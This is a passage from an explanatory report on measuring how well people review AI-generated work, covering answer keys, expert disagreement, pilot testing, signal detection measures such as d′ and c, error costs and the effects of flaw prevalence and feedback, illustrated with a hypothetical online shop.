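The AI raised the students' accuracy against the repository's labels from 60.4% to 65.3%, a statistically significant gain. Their accuracy against the panel's grades on the 27 clear images rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not significant in the main analysis. Much of the apparent benefit came from the doubtful images, where seeing the AI's answer moved 116 verdicts towards the repository's label and 26 away from it.

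This doesn't prove that the AI contaminated the answer key. The repository's labels were not AI-assisted, and Baltay and colleagues found no sign that the classifier sided with them especially often on disputed images. The panel wasn't clearly right either, since its members' agreement before discussion was only 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But a researcher with only the repository's labels would have reported a clear benefit that depended heavily on images the panel could not classify.

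### When experts disagree

The shop's experts will sometimes disagree about a change. The people building the test can get them to agree on a verdict, leave the case out, or score reviewers against the range of expert opinions. They should choose before seeing any reviewer's answers, because the choice can affect the result.

Adjudication keeps hard cases in the test and gives each one a single answer. The experts should vote independently before they discuss a case, and the test builders should keep those votes, because discussion can make a close call look certain. In the X-ray study, images with identical initial ratings sometimes ended up with different final grades.

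Excluding doubtful cases makes the labels more dependable, but the scores then apply only to clear cases, and the balance of diseased and healthy cases may change. The 27 clear X-rays comprised 21 diseased knees and six healthy ones, so answering "diseased" every time would have scored 78%, about as well as the students did unaided. Exclusion also affected which kinds of error appeared. With the doubtful images left out, every AI error that the students accepted was a missed case of disease. When Baltay and colleagues put those images back and counted them as healthy, 247 of the 354 accepted errors were false alarms, but when they counted them as diseased, all 533 accepted errors were missed cases of disease.

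A spread of opinion can also enter the score directly. If *p* is the share of experts who would reject a case, the case counts as *p* of a flawed case and 1 − *p* of a sound one:

- catch rate = sum of *p* over the cases the reviewer rejects ÷ sum of *p* over all cases
- false-rejection rate = sum of (1 − *p*) over the cases the reviewer rejects ÷ sum of (1 − *p*) over all cases

Suppose a test has three changes. All five experts would reject the first, three would reject the second, and none would reject the third. A programmer who follows the majority rejects the first two, for a catch rate of 100% and a false-rejection rate of 0.4 ÷ 1.4, or 29%. Accepting the second change would cut the false-rejection rate to zero but also lower the catch rate to 63%. Nobody can get a perfect score on such a test, so the shop should report the best attainable result alongside the programmer's actual result.

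This method suits questions of judgement, such as whether an AI-written apology to a customer is too curt. It is a poor way to decide whether refunds work, because an expert who overlooked a bug would count as holding a legitimate minority opinion. When votes are turned into a yes or no, the result also depends on the threshold. Among Schroeder and colleagues' unaided labellers, the overlap with GPT-4's labels was 40% when three of the five had to agree and 8% when all five did.

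When many cases remain doubtful, it is most informative to report results for the clear cases first, then repeat the analysis twice, counting the doubtful cases as flawed and then as sound. A conclusion that holds in all three analyses is much safer.

### Checking difficulty in a pilot

Case builders are poor judges of how hard their own cases are because they already know the answers. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) ran a pilot with six people before studying 36 others in *Looks Fine to Me*, but their cases still varied widely in difficulty.

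Each of the 36 participants completed six short Python tasks in two rounds of three. An AI agent wrote the code, and participants could read it, run it, edit it or question the agent before submitting the code. In each round, the agent produced one correct solution, one with a silent defect that the supplied checks missed, and one with a visible failure that they caught. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. In the billing task, for example, the code with the silent defect ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing it with a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal the error.

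Participants resolved 10 of 36 silent defects (27.8%) in the first round. After seeing how their first three solutions had done, they resolved 18 of 35 (51.4%) in the second. The rate by task ranged from 8% (1 of 12), for code that wrongly merged back-to-back classes in a timetable, to 75% (9 of 12), for the billing task. The overall rate of 39% therefore depends heavily on the choice of tasks. It would have been 46% without the timetable task and 32% without the billing task.

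The pilot had not revealed this spread. If its six participants followed the same plan as the main study, only about two of them were shown each silent defect. Ten people per case would give a margin of error of about 30 percentage points either way, crude but enough to identify cases that nearly everyone or nearly no one gets right. Such cases do little to distinguish stronger reviewers from weaker ones, but dropping all the very hard ones will overstate how well people do at work. A pilot can also determine how long the test should be. Kaufman and colleagues stopped at ten assertions because their pilot participants began to lose attention after that.

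Asking people how sure they are won't reveal the hard cases. For 34 of the 43 silent defects left unresolved (79%), participants handed over the work with a confidence of 4 or 5 out of 5. Their actions were more informative. They went beyond the compulsory checks in 65 of the 71 silent-defect tasks, but targeted checking produced evidence that exposed the defect in only 35. They recognised the defect in 30 of those 35 tasks and fixed it in 26, and they resolved two more defects by other routes. A score based on repairs would therefore count four recognised defects as misses.

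Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when a correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks involved just six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. Overall, participants did about equally well on silent defects before a visible failure (39%) and after one (40%).

The study included 72 tasks with correct code, but the paper reports no outcome for unnecessary changes to it. One participant said that failing a task in the first round had suggested "a trap", so they checked more thoroughly in the second. Recognition rose from 31% to 54% between rounds, and suspicion alone can't repair a defect, so participants probably got better at finding defects. The results don't show whether they also began to change code that worked.

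### Keeping cases unseen

A case loses its value once reviewers know the answer. The shop should keep reference answers away from the programmers it tests, and replace cases after discussing them with anyone who may take the test again. This is especially important for matched pairs, because two programmers who compare their versions can find the alteration in seconds.

Published cases are risky even if no programmer has read them, because a reviewer may consult an AI tool that learned the answers in training. OpenAI cites this kind of contamination as one reason for abandoning SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of SWE-bench. Published labels can also be wrong. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of problems that models often failed, in which at least 59.4% of the problems had tests that rejected correct solutions.

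Inserted flaws can also be recognizable by their style. McAleese and colleagues tested this by training models to guess whether someone had tampered with a piece of code. Small models did poorly, though larger ones did better. The shop could ask an engineer who isn't taking the test to sort its cases into tampered and untampered using only the layout, comments and file dates. If the engineer does clearly better than chance, programmers could pass the test without checking whether the code works.

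## Scoring reviewers: separating skill from leaning

With forty labelled changes and an answer key, the online shop can calculate a catch rate and a false-rejection rate for each programmer. Comparing two programmers is easy if one does better on both. Often, though, the one who catches more flaws also rejects more sound work. The higher catch rate could then come from greater skill, a greater readiness to reject, or both.

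Signal detection theory separates a reviewer's skill from their leaning. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, traces it to Gustav Fechner, who proposed in 1860 that random noise in the nervous system makes the same weight feel slightly heavier or lighter each time a person lifts it. The modern theory dates from the 1950s, and researchers have since applied it to medical diagnosis, factory inspection and lie detection. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed using it for people who look for errors in AI outputs, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats the monitoring of AI systems the same way.

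### A threshold on suspicion

Suppose that a programmer feels some degree of suspicion after reading a change. Flawed changes arouse more suspicion on average, but some sound changes arouse more than some flawed ones. A graph of how often each degree of suspicion occurs shows two overlapping bell curves, with the curve for flawed changes further to the right. The programmer rejects any change that arouses more suspicion than some threshold.

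Discrimination, or d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance, in standard deviations, between the peaks of the two curves. It is zero for a programmer who can't tell flawed changes from sound ones. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the peaks. A programmer with a negative c rejects on slight suspicion and so leans towards rejection, while one with a positive c leans towards acceptance.

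Nobody can observe suspicion directly, but the catch rate (H) and the false-rejection rate (F) are enough to calculate both quantities. The function z, the inverse of the normal distribution, converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. In Excel it is NORM.S.INV. The formulas are:

- d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

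They follow from the picture. If zero is midway between the two peaks, the sound curve peaks at −d′/2 and the flawed curve at d′/2. With the threshold at c, z(H) is the flawed peak's distance above the threshold, d′/2 − c, and z(F) is the sound peak's, −d′/2 − c (usually a negative number). So z(H) − z(F) = d′, and z(H) + z(F) = −2c.

Readers of published results should check which sign convention is used for c. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) warn in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* that some authors omit the minus sign, which reverses the meaning of positive and negative values. The formula printed in Wixted's article omits it, but the worked example there follows the convention used here.

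### Three reviewers with the same skill

That example compares two imaginary people taking a memory test, but their scores could also be those of two reviewers, A and B. Reviewer C is B's mirror image. Assume that 10% of the cases the reviewers see are flawed, and that a miss counts as 20 units of loss and a false rejection as one.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 84% | 98% | 50% |
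| False-rejection rate | 16% | 50% | 2% |
| d′ | 1.99 | 2.05 | 2.05 |
| c | 0 | −1.03 | +1.03 |
| Accuracy | 84% | 54.8% | 93.2% |
| Balanced accuracy | 84% | 74% | 74% |
| Expected cost per case | 0.464 | 0.490 | 1.018 |

All three have a d′ of about 2, so according to the theory they are equally good at telling flawed cases from sound ones and differ only in where they put the threshold. Their accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, ranges from 54.8% to 93.2%. C scores highest mainly by accepting nearly everything in a stream that is 90% sound.

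The shop needs this distinction to decide what to do about a poor score. If B's rejections are holding up too much good work, B needs to demand stronger evidence before rejecting, and a course on finding bugs wouldn't fix that. Stanislaw and Todorov describe a similar case from radiology. In 1949 the president of the Radiological Society of North America drew attention to radiologists who classified the same X-ray differently. Researchers later found that different leanings explained part of the disagreement. Radiologists were then told to read all the images with a low threshold first, and to re-examine the positive ones with a high threshold.

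### Costs and the best leaning

Accuracy treats a miss and a false rejection as equally bad. If *p* is the flaw share, the expected cost per case is:

*p* × (1 − H) × cost of a miss + (1 − *p*) × F × cost of a false rejection

A's cost per case is 0.1 × 0.16 × 20 + 0.9 × 0.16 × 1, or 0.464. C, the most accurate of the three, costs more than twice as much. Even rejecting every change unread would cost the shop less than relying on C, at 0.9 per case. With these rates and this flaw share, C is the cheapest reviewer only if a miss costs less than about 3.7 times as much as a false rejection. A is the cheapest between about 3.7 and 22 times, and B is the cheapest above that.

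The same costs determine where a reviewer ought to put the threshold. Before anyone reads a change, the odds that it is flawed are *p*/(1 − *p*), or 1 to 9. Reading it multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often flawed changes arouse this degree of suspicion than sound ones do. Rejecting is the cheaper choice once the new odds, multiplied by the cost of a miss, exceed the cost of a false rejection. Rearranged, the rule is to reject when:

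likelihood ratio > [(1 − *p*)/*p*] × [cost of a false rejection / cost of a miss]

In the example, the right-hand side is 9 × 1/20, or 0.45, so the reviewer should reject some changes that look somewhat more like sound ones than flawed ones. This means rejecting any change with more than a 1 in 21 chance of being flawed.

When the two curves have the same width, the likelihood ratio at a distance *x* from the midpoint is e to the power d′*x*. The best c is therefore ln(0.45)/d′ = −0.80/2 = −0.40. *Stimulus expectation alters decision criterion but not sensory signal*, a study of visual perception, uses the same formula for a task where both errors count equally, so only the odds matter.

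A reviewer with a d′ of 2 and a c of −0.40 would catch 92% of flawed cases and reject 27% of sound ones. The cost would be 0.408 per case, lower than for A, B or C, but accuracy would be only about 75%. So a leaning towards rejection is not an error in itself. Here A is slightly too lenient and B is much too strict. If only 1% of changes were flawed, the best c would be +0.80, and A would be rejecting too readily. Kaivanto and Steel (2019) make the general point, in a paper about evidence in science, that nobody can decide where a threshold belongs without knowing the base rate.

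The best c also depends on skill. For a weaker reviewer with a d′ of 1, it is −0.80, which means rejecting about 62% of sound cases. Two programmers with quite different leanings may both be reviewing sensibly, so the shop should compare each programmer's c with the best value for their own d′.

All this assumes that someone can estimate the cost of a miss. A bug that overcharges every customer costs far more than one that misaligns a button, and a single average hides the difference. The shop can repeat the calculation with a miss costing 5, 20 and 100 to see whether its choice of reviewer changes. It should also base the formula on the share of flawed items in real work, not in the test, though reviewers may change their leaning when that share changes.

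### What each measure hides

Accuracy mostly reflects performance on whichever kind of case is more common. *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching* (Robson, Searston and colleagues, 2024) shows this with data from 44 fingerprint examiners and 44 novices, who judged whether pairs of prints came from the same finger. The examiners were cautious about declaring a match. In the paper's simulated tests, their lead in accuracy over the novices shrank when most pairs matched and grew when most did not, although nobody's skill had changed. Average d′ stayed nearly the same across these tests.

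Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the catch rate and the share of sound cases the reviewer accepts. A University of Birmingham handout gives an equivalent formula, 0.5 + (H − F)/2, for a test split evenly between the two kinds of case. Balanced accuracy still treats a 10-point rise in misses as no worse than a 10-point rise in false rejections. It also ranks A above B and C, although d′ rates all three as equal.

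This disagreement comes from different assumptions about how people recognise errors. Balanced accuracy fits the crude recognise-or-guess model described earlier, in which A recognises 68% of cases (H − F) and B and C only 48%. Signal detection theory assumes that suspicion comes in degrees, which Wixted argues better explains why people can say they are 80% or 90% sure, and not just sure or guessing. A single catch rate and false-rejection rate for each reviewer can't show which model is right, so the conclusion that A, B and C are equally skilled depends on assuming the signal detection model.

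Confidence ratings provide more information than accept-or-reject decisions. The shop could ask programmers to rate each change from 1 (certainly sound) to 6 (certainly flawed), then calculate H and F as if they had rejected everything rated 6, everything rated 5 or 6, and so on. Plotting each H against its F gives the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC, curve. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen flawed change gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting as half. If two flawed changes get ratings of 6 and 3, and two sound changes get 4 and 1, the flawed change has the higher rating in three of the four pairs, so the area is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A d′ of 2 corresponds to an area of about 0.92 if the assumptions behind d′ hold.

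The area doesn't depend on any one threshold, so it doesn't show what the reviewer actually does. A programmer who ranks every flawed change above every sound one, but merges them all anyway, gets a perfect 1. d′ also leaves out the threshold, so it needs to be reported with c. Expected cost reflects what happens to the work, but a high cost can come from either a lack of skill or the wrong threshold. The shop should therefore report H, F, d′ and c for each programmer and calculate the expected cost from them.

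An "unsure" button complicates all of these measures. Robson and colleagues describe a study in which handwriting examiners got 73% of cases right, got 4% wrong and called 23% inconclusive. Novices got 80% right and 12% wrong. Either group could be ranked higher, depending on how inconclusive answers are scored. Dropping them inflates the scores of people who avoid hard cases, and counting them as half right lowers the scores of people who would have done better than chance. Robson and colleagues suggest asking two questions, one that forces a choice and another about whether the evidence is sufficient. At the shop, programmers could give a verdict on every change and separately mark those they would pass to a colleague.

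### Perfect scores and unequal curves

The formula for d′ fails when a reviewer catches every flawed case or rejects no sound ones, because z(1) and z(0) are infinite. The usual remedy is based on the assumption that a longer test would have produced at least one error, and Stanislaw and Todorov describe two versions of it. The more common one changes only the extreme rates, replacing 1 with (*n* − 0.5)/*n* and 0 with 0.5/*n*, where *n* is the number of cases of that kind. The other, the log-linear method, adds 0.5 to the number of rejections and 1 to the number of cases, for both flawed and sound cases. Its advocates recommend applying it to every reviewer, whether or not the rates are extreme, and Stanislaw and Todorov report that it may work better.

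Either way, the d′ of a perfect scorer partly reflects the length of the test. With the log-linear method, a programmer who catches every flaw and rejects 20% of sound changes gets a d′ of 2.44 on a test with ten cases of each kind, 2.77 with twenty and 3.41 with a hundred. The shop should compare such scores only between tests of the same length. If many programmers get perfect scores, the shop needs harder cases.

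Pooling several reviewers' answers makes extreme rates less likely, but Stanislaw and Todorov would restrict this to people with similar skill and leaning. When pooled, B and C catch 74% of flawed cases and reject 26% of sound ones, which gives a d′ of 1.29, far below the 2.05 each has alone. Calculating d′ for each person and then averaging is safer.

The formula also assumes that both curves are normal and have the same width. Equal width is doubtful for AI outputs, since some flaws are far harder to spot than others, as Dissanayake and colleagues found. Suppose that the suspicion aroused by flawed changes has a standard deviation 1.5 times that for sound ones, and that the peaks are two of the smaller standard deviations apart. A reviewer with a low threshold might catch 91% of flaws and reject 50% of sound changes, for a d′ of 1.33. If the same reviewer raised the threshold until they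 caught 50% of flaws and rejected 2.3% of sound changes, d′ would rise by half, to 2.00, with no change in skill.

Stanislaw and Todorov point out that the shop can't tell from accept-or-reject verdicts whether the two curves are equally wide, but it can from ratings. If the shop plots z(H) against z(F) for each cut-off, the points should fall roughly on a straight line, and the slope estimates the width of the sound curve divided by that of the flawed curve. A slope well below 1 means that flawed cases vary more than sound ones. The area under the ROC curve is then a better measure of skill than d′.

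### More rejections without more skill

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence for Dental Caries Detection*, a systematic review, describes a trial by Devlin and colleagues in which 23 dentists looked for tooth decay on 24 X-rays, some with prompts from an AI and some without. The prompts seem mainly to have made dentists readier to report decay. Dentists with prompts found 75.8% of the decay, compared with 44.3% for those without, but they also reported decay in 14.6% of healthy cases, compared with 3.7%. If a report of decay counts as a rejection, d′ (skill) rose from about 1.64 to 1.75, while c (leaning) fell from 0.97 to 0.18. This calculation is rough because it uses average rates for dentists who probably had different leanings. Being readier to report decay may still be worthwhile if untreated decay does serious harm.

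By contrast, *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* reports that with AI help, 13 readers found 88.5% of abnormalities instead of 54.2%, and correctly cleared 87.9% of normal findings instead of 80.7%. A change of threshold can't improve both rates at once, so these readers became better at telling normal from abnormal. In both studies, people used an AI to make a diagnosis rather than review its finished work.

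*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed a choice closer to a reviewer's decision, whether to accept or reject AI advice, in ten datasets with 1,229 people. When the AI disagreed with them, people rejected its answer in 80% of cases where it was wrong but also in 66% of cases where it was right. If rejecting wrong advice counts as a hit, these averages imply a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about −0.6. (The paper counts accepting correct advice as the hit, so its c has the opposite sign.) The remedy varied between datasets. In one, people identified fake hotel reviews with 51% accuracy, against 87% for the AI, so they would have done better simply by accepting more of its advice. In another, on the sentiment of book reviews, people's leaning was already near neutral, and only a large gain in discrimination would have matched the best alternative tested.

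*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest demonstration that accuracy can hide a change in leaning, although it tested AI overseers rather than people. Five AI models accepted or rejected restaurant recommendations made for a user with several requirements, such as a French restaurant in Nashville with a low price, good food and good service. Half of the recommendations broke exactly one requirement, and the overseer could always see a customer review that exposed the violation. Chen and colleagues varied the trace, an account of the steps the recommending assistant had supposedly taken, from no trace to a detailed description of checking each requirement.

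| | No trace | Detailed trace |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 99% | 100% |
| False-rejection rate | 39% | 60% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 70% |
| d′ | 2.42 | 2.66 |
| c | −0.94 | −1.59 |

These figures are for the version in which the customer reviews weren't labelled by restaurant. The overseers caught practically every error in both conditions, and the whole fall in accuracy came from a 21-point rise in false rejections. Someone who saw only the fall in accuracy might conclude that the detailed trace had fooled them into missing errors.

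The steady catch rate is stronger evidence than the steady d′. By the study's design, each catch rate in the table is based on about 285 judgements. With no misses, the d′ of 2.66 depends on the correction for perfect scores, so a modest loss of skill could go unnoticed. The evidence against each bad recommendation was also plainly visible, so the experiment can't show how overseers would handle a well-hidden flaw. The five models also reacted differently. With the fullest trace, which also included a claim that the requirement in question had been double-checked, false rejections rose from 58% to 96% for Qwen3-Next-80B and from 22% to 30% for Claude Opus 4.6.

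Chen and colleagues also calculated that, with equal numbers of flawed and sound recommendations, the detailed trace is worth having only if a miss is at least 15 times as harmful as a false rejection. If only 10% of recommendations were flawed and both error rates stayed the same, the figure would be 135.

### Credit for naming the actual defect

An overseer that rejects 60% of sound work will catch many flawed cases by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore checked the stated reason for each catch, and found that in 98% of catches the overseer named the requirement the recommendation had broken. They call these right-reason hits.

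The shop can calculate people's right-reason catch rate in the same way, as the share of flawed cases they reject for a real defect. Suppose reviewer B rejects 49 of 50 flawed changes but identifies a real defect in only 35. B's catch rate is 98%, and the right-reason catch rate is 70%. The other 14 rejections kept bad code away from customers, but whoever repairs those changes won't know what to fix, and the author could easily talk B out of a vague objection.

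Before anyone takes the test, the shop should write down what counts as naming the defect. "Refunds come out too high when the customer used a code" should earn credit, and "the refund logic looks risky" probably shouldn't. Two graders who don't know whose answers they are reading can then apply the rule independently. In a similar exercise by Chen and colleagues, two people sorted 103 reasons for false rejections without knowing the model or the condition, and their agreement was high, at 0.87 out of 1. In the unlabelled version, about 60% of the false rejections included the complaint that the overseer couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. Labels eliminated that complaint, but three of the five models still rejected more sound work as the trace became more detailed. Reasons for false rejections can reveal a fault in the review screen that the shop could fix.

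The right-reason catch rate should not go into the formula for d′. With B's 70% and the ordinary false-rejection rate of 50%, d′ would be 0.52 instead of 2.05, because vague rejections would count as false rejections on sound cases but not as catches on flawed ones. Asking for reasons may also change the behaviour the shop wants to measure. If programmers must explain only their rejections, accepting becomes the easier option. The shop can even this out by asking for a sentence on accepted changes as well, such as what the programmer checked.

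### How many cases and how many reviewers

If reviewer A catches 42 of 50 flawed cases, the catch rate is 84%, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The margin is 1.96 × √[H(1 − H)/*n*], where H is the catch rate and *n* is the number of flawed cases. Halving the margin would take about 200 flawed cases. This formula is unreliable for rates near 0% or 100%, where a Wilson interval, which most statistical software can calculate, is better. A's Wilson interval runs from about 71% to 92%.

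Even a test with 50 flawed and 50 sound cases gives only a rough estimate of d′. A's d′ of 2 has a margin of error of about 0.6 either way, so the test can't distinguish A from a reviewer with a d′ of 1.7. The estimate is even less stable when a reviewer's hit rate or false-alarm rate is close to 0% or 100%. One more miss would lower A's d′ from 1.99 to 1.91, but B's from 2.05 to 1.75.

These margins are valid only if each verdict is a separate piece of evidence, which is not the case when many people judge the same few cases. Suppose 20 programmers review the same ten flawed changes, and all of them catch the same eight and miss the same two. The catch rate is 80%, and counting all 200 verdicts separately gives a margin of 5 or 6 points. But the test covered only ten changes, and another ten might include no hard ones, or four. The margin for changes of this kind is therefore nearer 25 points.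 Chen and colleagues had 4,551 judgements but only 19 tasks, so they based their margins on the tasks. They also repeated the analysis 19 times, leaving out a different task each time, to check that no single task had produced the result.

Robson and colleagues simulated a training course that taught people nothing, testing them on 24 cases before it and a different 24 after. When three of the later cases were very easy, the trainees showed a statistically significant improvement more than half the time. The shop can guard against this by having half the programmers start with one set of cases and half with the other, or by drawing each person's cases at random from a large pool.

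Reviewers vary as well. In the ultrasound study, AI help raised the share of abnormalities found by 18 percentage points for one reader and by 66 for another. An average over two or three readers could have been almost anywhere between those figures. The shop needs many cases to measure how well one particular programmer reviews. To find out whether a new review screen would help its whole staff, including future hires, it also needs to test many programmers.

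The analysis should then allow for variation among both reviewers and cases. One method is to draw reviewers and cases at random from the results, allowing repeats, and recalculate the score. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the scores gives an approximate interval. Another is a multilevel model, which estimates the overall result, the variation among reviewers and the variation among cases. *Functions for traditional and multilevel approaches to signal detection theory* (2009) argues for such models and provides free software for fitting them. With only three or four reviewers, neither method reveals much about reviewers in general, however many cases each has judged.

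## How the share and order of flawed cases change behaviour

Half of the changes in the online shop's test are flawed. At work the share may be far lower, especially once the AI tool improves. How readily people reject a change depends on how common flaws are, so a programmer's catch rate and false-rejection rate can differ between the test and the job even if the individual changes are equally hard to judge. The order of the cases can also affect verdicts.

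### Missing what is rare

When targets are rare, people miss a larger share of them and usually raise fewer false alarms. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for a tool in displays of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs, a rough imitation of X-rayed luggage. When they cut the share of displays containing a tool from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose fourfold, according to a summary in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, also found the effect in professional baggage screeners, so training doesn't remove it.

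Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, looked for the effect in a hospital. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists, slowly enough that the share of cancers rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases, half of them with cancer, in one session of about three hours.

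The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers at work and 12% of the same cancers in the session. False alarms rose from 20% at work to 27% in the session, though this difference could be due to chance. In the session, all six radiologists found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed at work, and each of the other eight was found by at least one radiologist.

The two settings differed in more than the share of cancers. In the session, the radiologists knew that they were in a study and that no patient was waiting. Evans and colleagues think this should, if anything, have made them less careful in the session, so it would be unlikely to explain why they missed more cancers at work. They say a cleaner comparison isn't possible because radiologists would notice at once if even 10% of their screening patients had cancer, and a laboratory session with cancer in 1% of cases would need 5,000 mammograms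 to include 50 cancers.

### A higher threshold or a shorter look

Some of this is sensible, since the best value of c rises as flaws get rarer. Evans and colleagues accept that reluctance to report unlikely events usually serves people well, but doubt that it does in cancer screening, where a miss is so harmful.

The best summary of the laboratory evidence, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), fits a change in people's threshold for reporting a target. It pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each comparing a condition where about half the cases contained targets with one where 30% or fewer did. When targets were rare, people leaned further towards answering "absent", by an average of 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell whether a target was present differed by only 0.13 standard deviations, which could be chance. The shift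 towards "absent" was larger when the difference in target frequency was larger. The true average shift is probably smaller than 1.8, because small studies reported the largest shifts and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

A shift in c doesn't prove that people looked just as carefully. One leading theory has two thresholds, one for how much evidence someone needs before calling an item a target and one for how long they search before giving up. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* cites evidence that many misses of rare targets come from giving up before inspecting the target. It also cites eye-tracking studies of radiologists, in which more than a third of misses occurred because the radiologist never looked at the area around the cancer. Other misses occur when someone who has pressed "absent" many times in a row presses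 it again too soon. People can often correct these mistakes if given the chance.

One programmer at the shop might notice an odd line in the refund code but let the bug through because the tool is nearly always right. Another might miss the bug because they never open the file. A reminder of what refund errors cost might be enough for the first programmer, but the second has to read more of the code. The shop can tell them apart by logging which files people open and for how long, and by asking for a suspicion rating with each verdict. If a programmer rated the missed bugs as more suspicious than sound changes, they noticed something but set their threshold for rejecting a change too high.

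d′ is a weaker guide. Giving up early should lower it, since a bug can't arouse suspicion in someone who hasn't looked at it, but less searching also means fewer chances of a false alarm. Some studies do find poorer discrimination when targets are rare. *You shall not pass*, on spotting fake identity cards, reports smaller areas under part of the ROC curve when fakes were rare. The averages in the hospital study imply a d′ of about 1.4 at work and 1.8 in the session, as well as a rise in c from −0.28 in the session to +0.16 at work. That calculation is rough, because it treats 14 radiologists as one.

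### When rarity makes people stricter

Rare flaws can also have the opposite effect. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025) describes experiments that Levari and colleagues published in 2018. Participants saw dots one at a time, ranging from blue to purple, and said whether each was blue. At first, half the dots came from the blue end. As blue dots became rarer, participants called more of the ambiguous ones blue. In other experiments, people judged more neutral faces threatening when threatening faces became rare, and more borderline research proposals unethical when unethical proposals became rare. Levari and colleagues called this prevalence-induced concept change. A reviewer affected in this way would reject more sound work as the AI improved.

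The direction of the change seems to depend largely on what people know about the share of targets. Someone who keeps answering "no" and is told each time that this was right can tell that targets are rare. Without feedback, a long run of "no" answers could mean that targets are rare or that the person has become too lenient, and the natural correction is to say "yes" more often. Lyu and colleagues conclude from earlier work that the prevalence effect is likely when people get feedback after each case or already know that targets are rare. Concept change is most likely when they have neither and the standard itself is vague, as with "unethical" or "blue".

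Concept change is also the less reliable of the two. Lyu and colleagues asked 25 novices and 21 medical professionals to pick out blast cells, whose presence in blood is often a sign of leukaemia, from images of white blood cells. Partway through, they lowered the share of blast cells from 50% to 20% without announcing it. With feedback, both groups leaned further towards "not a blast" after the change, though the professionals shifted less. Without feedback, neither group shifted significantly. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, found the same pattern in a much larger study of skin lesions.

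None of these studies involved people reviewing AI outputs, but their conditions suggest what might happen at the shop. The prevalence effect is the greater danger for its programmers, because they know roughly how good the tool is and whether refunds work is a clear question. The staff who check whether AI-written apologies are too curt have a vague standard and little feedback, so they may start rejecting neutral messages if the tool stops producing rude ones.

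In the pooled studies, giving people feedback after every case made the shift towards "absent" about one standard deviation larger. Most workplaces give much less feedback, so laboratory studies may overstate the effect at work. Caruso and colleagues also describe a mammography experiment in which summaries that exaggerated people's misses made them too ready to report cancer. A software company that circulates every bug its programmers let through, but never mentions the good changes they turned down, could similarly make them too ready to reject code.

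### How checked cases affect unchecked ones

Companies that pay people to label data often mix in cases with known answers, to score the labellers and give them feedback. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) found in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* that the make-up of these cases changes how people judge the other cases. Their participants were classifying blood cells as blast or non-blast, not reviewing AI outputs.

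They first reanalysed an experiment in which students classified cells without feedback. One group knew that only 10% of the cells in most of its blocks were blasts, and its members missed an average of 51.1% of the blasts. Taking the majority verdict of seven people, a common remedy for individual mistakes, raised the miss rate further. The reason is easiest to see with three people. If each independently catches a given blast with probability *h*, the majority catches it with probability *h*³ + 3*h*²(1 − *h*), which is higher than *h* only if *h* is above one half. With seven independent people, a catch rate of 60% becomes 71%, and a catch rate of 40% becomes 29%. A software team that sends each change to several programmers and follows the majority could therefore catch fewer of the rarest bugs than it would with one reviewer.

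Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, an app whose users compete for small cash prizes by labelling medical images. A third of the images were feedback cases. Participants learned the right answer after each one, and their results on these cases determined their place on the leaderboard. Blasts made up 20% of the feedback cases for some groups and 50% for others. The other two-thirds of the images had no feedback, and 20% of them were blasts in every group.

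When 20% of the feedback cases were blasts, people missed roughly 35–40% of blasts and raised false alarms on 10–15% of the other cells. When 50% were blasts, they missed fewer and raised more false alarms, which brought the two error rates much closer together. The mix of unchecked images was the same in both conditions, so the difference must have come from the feedback cases.

The effect may not have come from the feedback itself. When half the feedback cases were blasts, blasts made up 30% of all the images people saw (⅓ × 50% + ⅔ × 20%), compared with 20% otherwise. The leaderboard also rewarded different guesses. Answering "no" when unsure tends to improve a person's score if 80% of the scored images are non-blasts, but gives no advantage if half are. Whichever of these mattered most, a company that changes its feedback cases should expect its labels to change.

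Some groups gave a probability that the cell was a blast instead of a yes or no. Averaging nine people's probabilities led to fewer misses than pooling nine yes-or-no answers, which still missed 28% of blasts when feedback was at 20%. Epping and colleagues also corrected the probabilities using the feedback cases. If *r* is the original probability and *r*′ the corrected one, the formula is:

ln[*r*′/(1 − *r*′)] = α ln[*r*/(1 − *r*)] + β

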